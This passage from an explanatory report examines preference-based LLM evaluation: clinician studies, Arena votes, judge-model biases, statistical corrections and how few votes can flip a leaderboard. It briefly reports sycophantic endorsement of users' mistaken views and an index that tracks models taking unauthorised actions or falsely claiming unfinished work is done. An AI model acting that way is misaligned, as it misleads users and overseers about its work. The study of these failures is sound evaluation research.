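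The study had complete ratings and text features for both responses in 5,168 comparisons. The same clinician gave both the preference and the ratings, which made it possible to check whether the chosen response was also the one the clinician considered more accurate.

| | Chosen response rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen response rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
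| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues report that the chosen response was no more accurate than the other in 39.0% of cases and no more harmless in 46.0%. In 19.8% of cases, it was no better on any of the available safety criteria. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

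The researchers also tested which differences between two responses best predicted the clinician's choice. They used a pseudo-R², where 0 means no better than a coin flip and 1 means perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness, which they call "surface" features, reached 0.588. Refusals and advice to escalate a case had almost no predictive value. All the features together reached 0.731.

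A prediction based on accuracy and harmlessness typically gave the clinician's actual choice a probability of about 73%. This was 75% for a prediction based on length, clarity and completeness, and 83% for one based on all the features. The surface features therefore predicted choices only slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

### Does the clinicians' study support its conclusion?

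In most of the "no better" cases, clinicians gave the two responses the same accuracy score. When the scores differed, clinicians preferred the response they considered more accurate 97% of the time. The equivalent figure for harmlessness was 93%.

Ties are common on a five-point scale. Suppose half of all responses score 2, three in ten score 1, and the rest split evenly between 0 and −1. Two responses drawn at random would then tie 36% of the time. Two responses that both score 1 can still differ in accuracy. If two responses are both fully accurate, the clinician has to choose on some other basis, and choosing the clearer one isn't a failure of the method.

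The label "surface" is also questionable for two of the three features. An answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction is unsafe because it is incomplete, and a patient or a busy doctor can misread unclear instructions. The separate scores for the two groups of features add up to far more than the combined 0.731, so the groups overlap heavily. Comparing 0.551 with 0.588 therefore can't show that clinicians put presentation ahead of safety.

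On the other hand, the 97% may be too high. A clinician who likes a response may give it a higher accuracy score because of the halo effect, or to be consistent with their choice. Clinicians also agreed with each other less about accuracy than about several other criteria, so the accuracy scores aren't a firm standard. The study didn't include independent fact-checks, which could have shown how many errors clinicians missed in both their ratings and their choices.

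The evidence about whole models is harder to interpret. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest preference score, although 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures. Elhassan and colleagues contrast this with the 7.2% of "a more conservative model". That figure belongs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which clinicians preferred second most, so the contrast is hardly evidence that they dislike safe models. Across the 12 models that the study lists, the correlation between preference rank and the harmlessness failure rate is close to zero. (A chart in the study gives −0.64, which the listed rates don't reproduce.)

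The models did not all answer the same prompts, so a correlation near zero is less worrying than it would be if they had. Models that can read images received more of the difficult image-based cases. In heart-trace (ECG) cases, 89.9% of responses failed on accuracy or harmlessness. A model that often gets such cases will have a high failure rate even if it beats its rivals on them. Its preference score isn't lowered in the same way, because each comparison is between responses to the same case. Elhassan and colleagues warn about this difference, which could explain much of the mismatch between the two measures.

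The study's strongest point is that a preference score can't measure how often a model gives unsafe answers, because when both answers are dangerous, the less dangerous one is still preferred. Anyone deciding whether to use a model in a hospital also needs to know its failure rate.

### Accuracy in Arena votes

Arena's voters aren't usually experts in what they ask about, and nobody tells them to check facts. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, November 2026) examined how accuracy and style affected about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. A judge model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. The average score was 7.5; about 40% of responses scored 10, and 15% scored 3 or less.

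They then fitted a formula much like the style-adjusted Bradley-Terry model. Each response gets a value for the model that wrote it, plus values for its length, formatting and tone, minus a penalty for inaccuracy:

value = model + style − L(s)

Here L(s) is the penalty for an accuracy score of s. The difference between two responses' values gives the probability that one beats the other, using the same curve as Bradley-Terry. The software estimated a separate penalty for each score, so a drop from 10 to 9 could add a different amount to the penalty than a drop from 3 to 2. The only restriction was that a lower score could never have a smaller penalty.

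The table shows how often an average voter would prefer a response that scored 10 to an otherwise equal response with a lower score, assuming that the voter doesn't reject both.

| Score of the less accurate response | Win rate of the response scored 10 |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

Accuracy had the largest effect of any factor in the formula, but it mattered much less near the top of the scale than at the bottom. A response that scored 7 would beat one that scored 3 in 73% of comparisons, and voters almost never chose a response that scored 0.

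A response one standard deviation longer than another, and otherwise equal, would win 60% of the time, slightly more than the 57% for an accuracy score of 10 against a 7. In the formula, that much extra length roughly makes up for a drop in accuracy from 10 to 6. Arena responses vary so much in length, though, that one standard deviation means roughly three times as many tokens.

Accuracy also mattered less on prompts where voters tended to choose long, heavily formatted answers. Where this tendency was one standard deviation stronger, the win rate of a response scoring 10 for accuracy against one scoring 7 fell from 57% to 54%. These estimates are for an average voter, and Fradkin and colleagues found that individuals differed widely in how much weight they gave accuracy.

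All of this depends on the judge model's scores. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore a sample of the responses. With scores grouped into low, middle and high, the two judges agreed on an estimated 81% of responses. They mostly agreed on high scores but often disagreed on intermediate ones.

Random mistakes in the scores would make accuracy look less important than it is. If some responses that scored 7 were as accurate as the ones that scored 10, accuracy gave voters no reason to prefer the 10, and they would seem not to care about it. A computer can count length exactly, so the estimate for length doesn't have this problem, and the study may understate the importance of accuracy relative to length. But a judge model can also be biased. If it gave higher accuracy scores to polished responses, and voters liked polish too, accuracy would look more important than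 it is.

Some of the apparent effect of length may come from rewarding useful content, as with Arena's style adjustment. The same is probably true of the clinicians' preference for longer responses.

### Large errors and small ones

Clinicians nearly always chose the response they considered more accurate, while Arena's voters only slightly preferred a response scored 10 to one scored 7. These results may not conflict, because the clinicians' figure covers only differences that the clinician had noticed and thought worth a point on a coarse scale, and the Arena figures also include differences that the voter never noticed.

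An error can change a preference only if the annotator notices it and thinks it matters. Suppose an annotator notices the error with probability q and then always rejects the response. If the annotator misses it, style decides, and the false response wins with probability f. The accurate response then wins with probability

P = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)

| Chance of noticing the error | Neither style is more attractive (f = 50%) | The false response is more attractive (f = 60%) |
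|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 94% |
| 54% | 77% | 72% |
| 20% | 60% | 52% |
| 10% | 55% | 46% |

The annotator in this example cares about the truth equally in every row, and only the difficulty of noticing the error changes. In the last row, the annotator prefers the false response in most comparisons.

Large errors are usually easier to notice than small ones, but some are hard to spot. Most people would notice the mistake if a response claimed that the Moon orbits Mars. Moon response B correctly says that tides have "despun" the Moon, meaning slowed its rotation. If it said that tides had sped the rotation up, the explanation would be badly wrong, but a reader who didn't know the physics would find it just as convincing.

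Errors can also be harder to notice in long responses. In the clinicians' study, preference scores correlated with accuracy across models at 0.62 for short responses, but only 0.01 for long ones. Accuracy failures were about twice as common in long responses (49.6% versus 24.1%). Difficult cases may produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so length isn't necessarily the cause. But a long response still gives a clinician more claims to check, and so more chances to miss an error.

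*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which people compared answers to ambiguous questions. Of the 96 comparisons, 39 were ties. In the other 57, people preferred the answer that a judge model had scored as more correct 41 times, or 72%, which is similar to the figure from the planted-error test. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%.

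Preferences contain information about accuracy. A model that often makes obvious mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. But if two models avoid obvious mistakes, a preference ranking is weak evidence of which is more accurate. If the only difference between two models were that one scored 10 and the other 9, detecting the resulting 53% win rate would take roughly 2,000 decisive votes, and a small difference in style could cancel out the better model's advantage.

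### When models know more than annotators

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes that annotators can easily see, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be too subtle for annotators to notice. Preferences could then become a less useful test of accuracy even if annotators are as careful as ever. Annotators can also mark down good responses, as the crowd workers did when they ranked a professional's translation below machine output. An annotator who knows less than the model may reject a correct response because it is unfamiliar or contradicts a mistaken belief.

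In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied emotional support by having GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. The model replied as a friend, as a therapist or without a role. When it replied as a friend, it more often endorsed the poster's view, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. This can feel supportive, but it may reinforce a mistaken view of what happened.

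Two clinically trained annotators and 94 lay raters then looked for these behaviours in the replies. In 30 cases, both trained annotators found a form of endorsement, but a majority of the lay raters found it in only 18 of them (60%), even though the questionnaire specifically asked about it. The lay raters also rated the three kinds of reply as about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 to 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4, so a leaderboard based on helpfulness would have shown almost no difference between them.

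Two judge models matched the trained annotators' average ratings of endorsement more closely (kappas of 0.63 and 0.65) than the average lay rating did (0.41). This suggests that models can sometimes detect what ordinary users miss. But the trained annotators agreed with each other only moderately (0.40), and the comparison used just 60 replies. Endorsement isn't always a mistake either, because sometimes the writer has been treated badly.

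The *JudgmentBench* results suggest that experts struggle too. In about a third of comparisons, the lawyers' choices didn't match the intended order of quality. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, which leaves little time to look up a case. Experts can recognise many errors that the public would miss, but they need time to look for them.

If no available annotator can reliably judge a response, collecting more preferences won't help. It is better to ask annotators an easier question, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited source or whether a program passes a test. Some claims can't be broken into easier questions, and an annotator's preference between two of them shows which one sounds more convincing to that annotator.

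### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to have someone other than the annotators check each response for accuracy before the ranking. The project then either removes responses with serious errors or shows the annotators the results of the check. Showing annotators a reference answer, as in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, works similarly. Removing false responses is safer, since the ChatGPT experiment suggests that some annotators will choose a response they know to be false. If all the responses to a prompt fail the check, the project should record that and not choose a preferred response.

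The main drawback of checking accuracy is the time it takes, because a long response can contain dozens of claims and someone has to look up each one. Checkers can concentrate on the claims that answer the question, but they will then miss errors in the details. Automated tools can do some of the checking. Findeis and colleagues built a tool that splits a response into separate claims and searches the web for each. When GPT-4o judged the planted-error pairs with simple instructions, the tool raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%. With more detailed instructions, GPT-4o reached 78% without the tool, and the tool added two points. The experiment didn't test whether the tool's findings would also help human annotators.

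Another remedy is to report failures separately, by publishing each model's win rate next to the share of its responses that contain a serious error. This requires ratings as well as comparisons, and a clear definition of a serious error. All the models should answer the same prompts, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the failure rates. The people who rate the responses should not be the ones who compare them, to limit the halo effect. Estimating a failure rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes around 460 rated responses per model.

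Elhassan and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in a single ranking. They reversed a clinician's vote if the clinician had rated the other response as more accurate or less harmful, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. In the fully rated comparisons, this would reverse at most about 6% of the votes. The method corrects only for errors that the clinician noticed. A combined ranking also doesn't show how often the winner fails, so it can't replace the separate failure rate.

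Expert review is the most expensive remedy if experts do all the judging. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, so a typical comparison uses $4 to $32 of their time. The 785 comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate would use about $3,100 to $25,000. Scoring a response against a detailed list of criteria took longer, at a median of 4.73 minutes.

In the translation study, simple ratings by professionals cost about as much as ratings by crowd workers, while error marking cost three times as much. The professionals' simple ratings put the systems in almost the same order as error marking did, so a project that only needs a ranking could hire professionals and skip the error marking. Error marking is worth the extra money when the systems are very close in quality or when developers need to know what to fix.

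A cheaper option is to have experts judge which response is more accurate in a random sample of the comparisons, without seeing which one the annotators preferred. With 200 pairs in which accuracy differs, the project could estimate to within about 7 percentage points how often its annotators choose the more accurate response. The sample has to include pairs on which the annotators agreed, because they may all have missed the same error. Adding some pairs with planted errors would also show which kinds of errors the annotators tend to miss.

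## Using a language model as the annotator

Ranking long responses takes people so much time that many projects give the job to a judge model, a language model used as the annotator. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two judge models compare research proposals that four AI systems had written on each of 100 topics. The four proposals on a topic totaled about 7,700 words, so a person reading 240 words a minute would need more than 50 hours to read the whole set once. Each judge model compared every pair of proposals on a topic in both orders on five criteria, for 6,000 verdicts per judge. As a check, two researchers ranked the proposals on 10 of the topics.

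### Pairs, ratings and lists

To judge a pair, the model receives the original prompt, both responses, the criteria and an instruction to answer with a label, such as A or B for the better response and C for a tie. The model computes a probability for each possible label before it produces one. A project can record only the most likely label, or it can keep the probabilities, so that a 70% probability for A counts as 0.7 of a win. The model can also be given one response to score or several to put in order.

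The choice of prompt affects how often the judge is right. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three small models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one response is labelled as better. The table shows how often each judge picked that response, using the better of two prompts, one with written reasoning and one without.

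| Judge model | Rates each response separately | Scores both responses together | Picks the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 69.7% |

GPT-4o did best when it chose directly between two responses, and the small models did best when they rated each response separately. Wang and colleagues think comparing two responses requires a more capable model. All four models date from 2024, so a project using a current model as the judge should run its own test before choosing a format.

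Using the judge's probabilities for each score, rather than only its most likely score, helped in most of the tests. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The responses tie on their most likely score, 7, but their average scores are 7.4 and 6.6. When GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs. The better response had the higher average in 72% of those ties.

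Asking the model to write out its reasoning before giving a score often made the results worse, because the model committed to one line of argument and its probabilities became more extreme. The tests didn't include models trained to reason at length.

Ranking six responses in a list takes one prompt, while comparing them in pairs, in both orders, takes 30. GPT-4o's lists agreed with unanimous human choices on 86.8% of pairs in a second test set, about the same as its direct comparisons. When GPT-4o had to write out every pairwise preference before the list, agreement fell to 83.7%. But the lists produced without that step depended most on the order in which the responses appeared.

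### How much the order matters

Ma and colleagues checked how often a verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two proposals. The ranges below cover two versions of the experiment, which differed in the source of research papers given to one of the four systems.

| Criterion | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 89.0–89.5% | 87.2–88.2% |
| Feasibility | 91.7–92.2% | 80.3–82.3% |
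| Expected effectiveness | 90.5–90.7% | 86.0–87.7% |
| Significance | 83.2–85.0% | 72.3–73.3% |
| Clarity | 91.2–92.0% | 74.2–76.0% |

Opus changed about a quarter of its verdicts on clarity and significance when the order of the proposals was swapped. Some of these changes were between a tie and a preference, and some may be random, since a model can also answer differently when it sees the same order twice. The figures come from comparisons of long research proposals and may not hold for short chat responses.

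For clarity, the choice of judge mattered more than the order. Sol preferred the study's own system to its closest rival in 77% of comparisons, counting ties as half, but Opus did so in only 34%. Each judge had a clear preference, so a project that used only one of them would have had no sign that the other disagreed.

Judging each pair in both orders prevents position from favouring one model, but the project still has to combine the two verdicts. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. Recording a winner for each order gives a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 65%, so A wins. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and ties allowed, averaging first raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, so even verdicts that change with the order contain useful information about which response is better.

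### Agreement between judge models and people

The two researchers in Ma and colleagues' study ranked the four proposals on each topic, with ties allowed. The table covers 150 comparisons between the study's system and three others.

| | Same verdict | One tie, one preference | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 44.0% | 46.0% | 10.0% |
| People and GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
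| People and Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0% | 27.7% | 7.3% |
| The two judge models | 82.0% | 11.3% | 6.7% |

Ties explain much of why the models seem to agree with people far better than people agree with each other. One of the two people called a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other person and both models called ties in at most 17% on any criterion. The person who often called ties affects every measurement of agreement between the two people, but only half of those between a person and a model. On clarity, the two people gave the same verdict only 20% of the time, yet they never preferred opposite proposals.

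Counting only opposite preferences can understate disagreement, because an annotator who always called a tie would never contradict anyone. The two people gave the same verdict in 44% of comparisons, including some shared ties, and opposite preferences in 10%. Both therefore chose a side in at most 54% of comparisons, and when they did, they disagreed at least 18% of the time.

The study's own system won most of these comparisons, which makes agreement easier. On novelty, neither the people nor the models preferred a rival more than 7% of the time, so a judge that chose the study's system every time would have seemed excellent. With only 10 topics, the true value of the 44% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%. Agreement was much weaker on ordinary Arena votes, where Han and Kim found a median kappa of 0.22 between judge models and voters.

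### Cycles and the choice of baseline

Judge models also produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models' responses to the same prompt and had a judge compare all three pairs. They showed the judge each pair twice in each order and averaged the results. They then counted the prompts on which the three preferences contradicted each other.

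With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) on about 4–6% of prompts when at least one model was clearly better or worse than the others, and on about 8% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 21–23% regardless of the models, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Position bias caused some of the cycles, but GPT-4 Turbo also produced them on prompts where the order of the responses didn't affect its preferences.

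Inconsistent preferences are a problem for benchmarks that save money by comparing every model with one fixed baseline, because a model's rank can then depend on which baseline is used. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of the comparisons between them. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. A benchmark with Claude 3 Opus as its baseline would therefore rank GPT-4 Turbo higher, although neither beats the other directly.

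Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline and got 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. That is a strict test, since two nearly equal models can swap places after a tiny change. But even between just two of the rankings, 39% of the models had different positions on average.

They recommend a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the results. A model's score then depends much less on the peculiarities of any one opponent. The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.81 to 0.85, or from 0.95 to 0.96 when both methods used AlpacaEval's length adjustment. A round robin of 20 models needs ten times as many comparisons as a fixed baseline. To add a new model with fewer comparisons, a project can compare it with a model in the middle of the ranking, then with one in the middle of the upper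 or lower half, depending on the result, and so on. This takes five opponents for a ranking of 20 models, and the resulting rankings matched Arena's almost as well as a full round robin did.

Other studies report far more cycles because they count them differently. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ELSPR* that 68% of responses were part of at least one cycle when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. They compared larger sets of responses to each prompt and included cycles that pass through ties. A few contradictory verdicts can put most of the responses in a large set into a cycle, so this figure can't be compared with the 4–8% for sets of three.

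### Consistent judges that are wrong

Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. After Yu and colleagues filtered contradictory verdicts out of the data used to train a smaller judge, the share of responses in cycles fell from 64% to 51%, but the judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows an even larger gap between consistency and agreement with people. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each rated 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average ratings of nine people was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama's scores were also 23 points higher than the people's, on average.

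A language model can easily pass a repeat test because, with little randomness in its output, it will give nearly the same answer to the same text whether or not that answer is right. The size of the gap in this study may not be typical, because the responses came from a tiny version of GPT-2 and the nine people agreed unusually well (an average correlation of 0.967). Larger judges would probably match people better, but a high repeat rate wouldn't prove that they do.

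A judge can also favour certain styles consistently. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five stylistic features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people compared the two versions of each of 100 responses, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

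Three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The models' preferences on length and vagueness also differed strongly from people's. A vague response makes many broad claims, such as that exercise "supports health", instead of explaining, for example, how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes. A judge biased toward vagueness might rank the vague Moon response D too high.

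Reward models had different biases. They scored flattering responses higher about as often as people preferred them, but their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of it, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54% of the time, and when only one contained a list, 66%. A reward model can learn to treat such a mild association as a rule. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the version with the added feature was labelled as worse, but this only reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

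Instructions may reduce some of these biases. Ma and colleagues told their judges to ignore length, and the longer proposal won fewer than half of the decided comparisons. However, the two strongest systems also wrote the shortest proposals, so the result doesn't prove that the instruction worked.

### Correcting the judge with a few human judgments

If a judge's errors are systematic, a project can estimate their size from a small set of human judgments and subtract them. In 2024, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to rankings. For a single pair of models, X and Y, it works like this:

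1. The judge model compares their responses to 10,000 prompts and prefers X on 60%.
2. People compare their responses to another 500 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, and prefer X on 54%.
3. The judge also compares those 500 and prefers X on 61%, so it overstates X's win rate by 7 points.
4. Subtracting 7 points from the judge's 60% gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

In symbols,

corrected win rate = H + λ(J₁ − J₂)

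where H is the people's figure for the small set, J₁ is the judge's figure for the large set and J₂ is its figure for the small set. The weight λ is 1 in the example, so the result is 54 + (60 − 61) = 53%. This form of the equation makes the judge's contribution clearer. The 500 prompts happened to suit X slightly better than the other 10,000 did, and the judge's two figures correct for that. If the judge is poor, the method lowers λ, and at λ = 0 only the human judgments count.

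How much the judge adds depends on how often it agrees with people about individual responses. For the win rates in this example and the best choice of λ, the 500 human judgments and 10,000 model judgments together are worth:

| Agreement between judge and people | Worth in human judgments |
|---|---|
| 62% (a kappa of 0.22) | about 525 |
| 75% | about 650 |
| 90% | about 1,300 |

At the kappa that Han and Kim found for a typical judge, 10,000 model judgments would therefore be worth about 25 human ones.

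Chatzi and colleagues rank many models by estimating all the corrected win rates together, along with their uncertainty. Each model then gets a range of possible ranks, from one place below all the models that are clearly better to one place above all those that are clearly worse.

One study used human votes to correct a language model's rankings of 12 models, with 6,336 comparisons in each trial. It checked the results against a ranking based on human votes for all of them. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most likely rank was wrong for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After correction with 990 human votes, it was wrong for 3. GPT-4 alone also gave narrower ranges of possible ranks, so the less accurate ranking looked more certain. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, combining its judgments with the 990 human votes was no better than using those votes alone.

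The original method assumes that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on earlier votes, which is often untrue on public leaderboards. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, correct for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that were unlikely to be selected. They also set a separate λ for each pair of models, since a judge may be better at comparing some models than others. They prove that even with a very good judge, a project can't estimate a pair's win rate with the usual precision if it lets human votes on that pair dwindle towards zero, because people's choices are partly unpredictable.

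The original method also needs human votes on every model. In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the rank of a new model that only judge models have compared. They use older models to learn how strongly each judge responds to differences that people care about, and how features such as length sway it. This works only if the judge treats the new model's responses as it treated the older models' responses, and if the measured features capture the judge's biases. Both assumptions could fail for a new model with an unfamiliar style. More model judgments also can't remove the uncertainty from the limited number of past human votes.

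### When the human judgments are biased

All of these methods treat human preferences as correct. Suppose people prefer the false Moon response C to the correct response B in 60% of comparisons because C is easier to read, while a judge model that has accurate knowledge of astronomy picks B in 95%. The correction treats the effect of that knowledge as bias and lowers B's win rate from 95% to about 40%. Collecting more human and model judgments would only make that estimate more precise.

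If people and the judge share a bias, such as a preference for long responses, the correction doesn't remove it. It can't detect dishonest votes either. Chatzi and colleagues assume that people vote truthfully and note that someone with a financial interest could vote strategically to promote a model.

The same arithmetic can measure accuracy if the judge model picks the more accurate response and experts fact-check the small set. In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers' time was worth $4 to $32 per comparison. At that rate, 500 checks would cost $2,000 to $16,000, and harder claims would take longer to check. Any errors the experts missed would remain in the corrected result.

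## Reading a ranking of models built from votes

Most people meet these methods in the form of a public leaderboard, and Arena's is the best known.

### How Arena collects votes

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor picks the better response, or chooses "tie" or "both bad", and the site then reveals the models' names, as Arena's *How It Works* explains. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. People can vote as often as they like.

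Arena throws out some votes before computing scores. It removes conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, and it limits the number of votes on the most frequently repeated prompts. In July 2025, Arena said the first step affected less than 4% of votes and the second around 10%. Since September 2025, it has also removed users whose voting patterns suggest they choose arbitrarily.

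Anyone can take part, so the voters are volunteers rather than a sample of the public. Their prompts lean towards computing. Arena (2026) counted 9.2 million votes in its text ranking on 22 November 2026, and its page for software and IT (2026) lists 3.1 million of them, about a third. Only 5.5% of prompts met Arena's standard for expert-level questions when it introduced that category in 2025. Since March 2026, Arena has collected votes inside ordinary chats, where the prompts are longer and harder, so scores from different years are based partly on different questions.

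Arena began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. Contrary Research counted 3.5 million votes by September 2025, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports more than 10 million by June 2026. By then, Arena had annualized revenue of $100 million from evaluations it sells to AI developers and other companies. Arena earns money from companies it ranks, so outsiders have good reason to check its work. They can check some of it because Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data.

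### What the current gaps mean

The table shows part of the text ranking for the last week of November 2026, from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column converts each gap in points into the share of comparisons the leader should win, counting ties as half.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
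| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 54% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 54% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 ±4 | 45,111 | 56% |

The leader is 15 points ahead of the third model, which implies a win rate of about 52% against it. If 35 of every 100 votes are ties, the leader would win about 35 and lose about 30. Few users would notice a difference that small.

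The margins of error show whether a gap is real, not whether it is large. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin for the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the top two models, that is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. Their measured gap is 7 points, so the true gap could be anything from −4 to 18, and either model could be the better one. Argon's 17-point lead over Opus 4.6 has a margin of about 6, so it is almost certainly real, but it corresponds to a win rate of only 52%.

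Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap, so treating every overlap as a tie, as readers often do, is too cautious. For example, the intervals for Carbon (1517 to 1537) and Neon (1504 to 1520) overlap, but the gap between the two ratings is 15 ±13, which just excludes zero.

Models that look equal in chat can differ a lot elsewhere. Fable 5.2 is level with the much older Opus 4.6 in the text ranking, but it comes first in Arena's web development ranking, 53 points ahead of Carbon, which corresponds to a 58% win rate. GPT-6 Astra is outside the top 15 for text but sixth for web development. The top ten models span 77 points in web development, compared with 26 in text. One likely reason is that many everyday prompts are now easy for all the leading models, so votes on them depend mostly on taste. A broken web page is also easier to notice than a subtle factual error.

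### What Arena measures besides votes

Arena has started to rank models by what happens while people use them. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, covers longer tasks in which models use tools. It records whether users download the files a model produces, express disapproval, ask the model to try again or have to correct it. The Alignment Index followed in October and tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions and claiming to have finished work that isn't done.

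These signals don't depend on anyone judging which response is better, but they have their own validity problems. Arena's first score for steerability measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made many mistakes had many chances to do well, but one that was right the first time got no credit. Arena changed the definition in September 2026. Two weeks later it corrected a similar flaw in its score for handling command-line errors, and many models' positions in the ranking changed. A user may also download a file without checking whether it's correct.

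### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how few votes someone could delete to change a ranking if they chose which ones. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models and deleted the votes that contributed most. They then refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check whether the two models had switched places. The method can miss some reversals, but those it reports are real because the refitting confirms them.

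Deleting 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena, as the site was then called. Rankings based on judge models were as fragile as those based on people.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the test to reversing votes and adding new ones. The table shows the smallest number of changes they found that replaced the leader. They stopped searching at 5% of the data.

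| Data | Comparisons | Deleted | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, images | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 | 55–77 |

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also got nine added votes when they could choose only which models to compare and had to let the higher-rated one win, so the votes didn't have to be surprising.

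Deleting a few votes can change a ranking because, in a Bradley-Terry fit, votes with more unexpected results have a larger effect on the scores. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one and loses, deleting that loss raises the strong model's score almost twice as much as deleting a loss to an equal. The 57,477 text votes covered 64 models, or about 1,800 votes per model. With that many votes, deleting one such loss raises a score by roughly 0.4 points, so deleting five can overturn a lead of nearly 2 points.

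The basketball row suggests that careless voters aren't the main cause of fragility, since game results don't come from votes. The gap between the top two matters most. Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench is sturdier because it uses expert judgments on carefully written prompts, but they also found that fragility depends on the gaps between scores.

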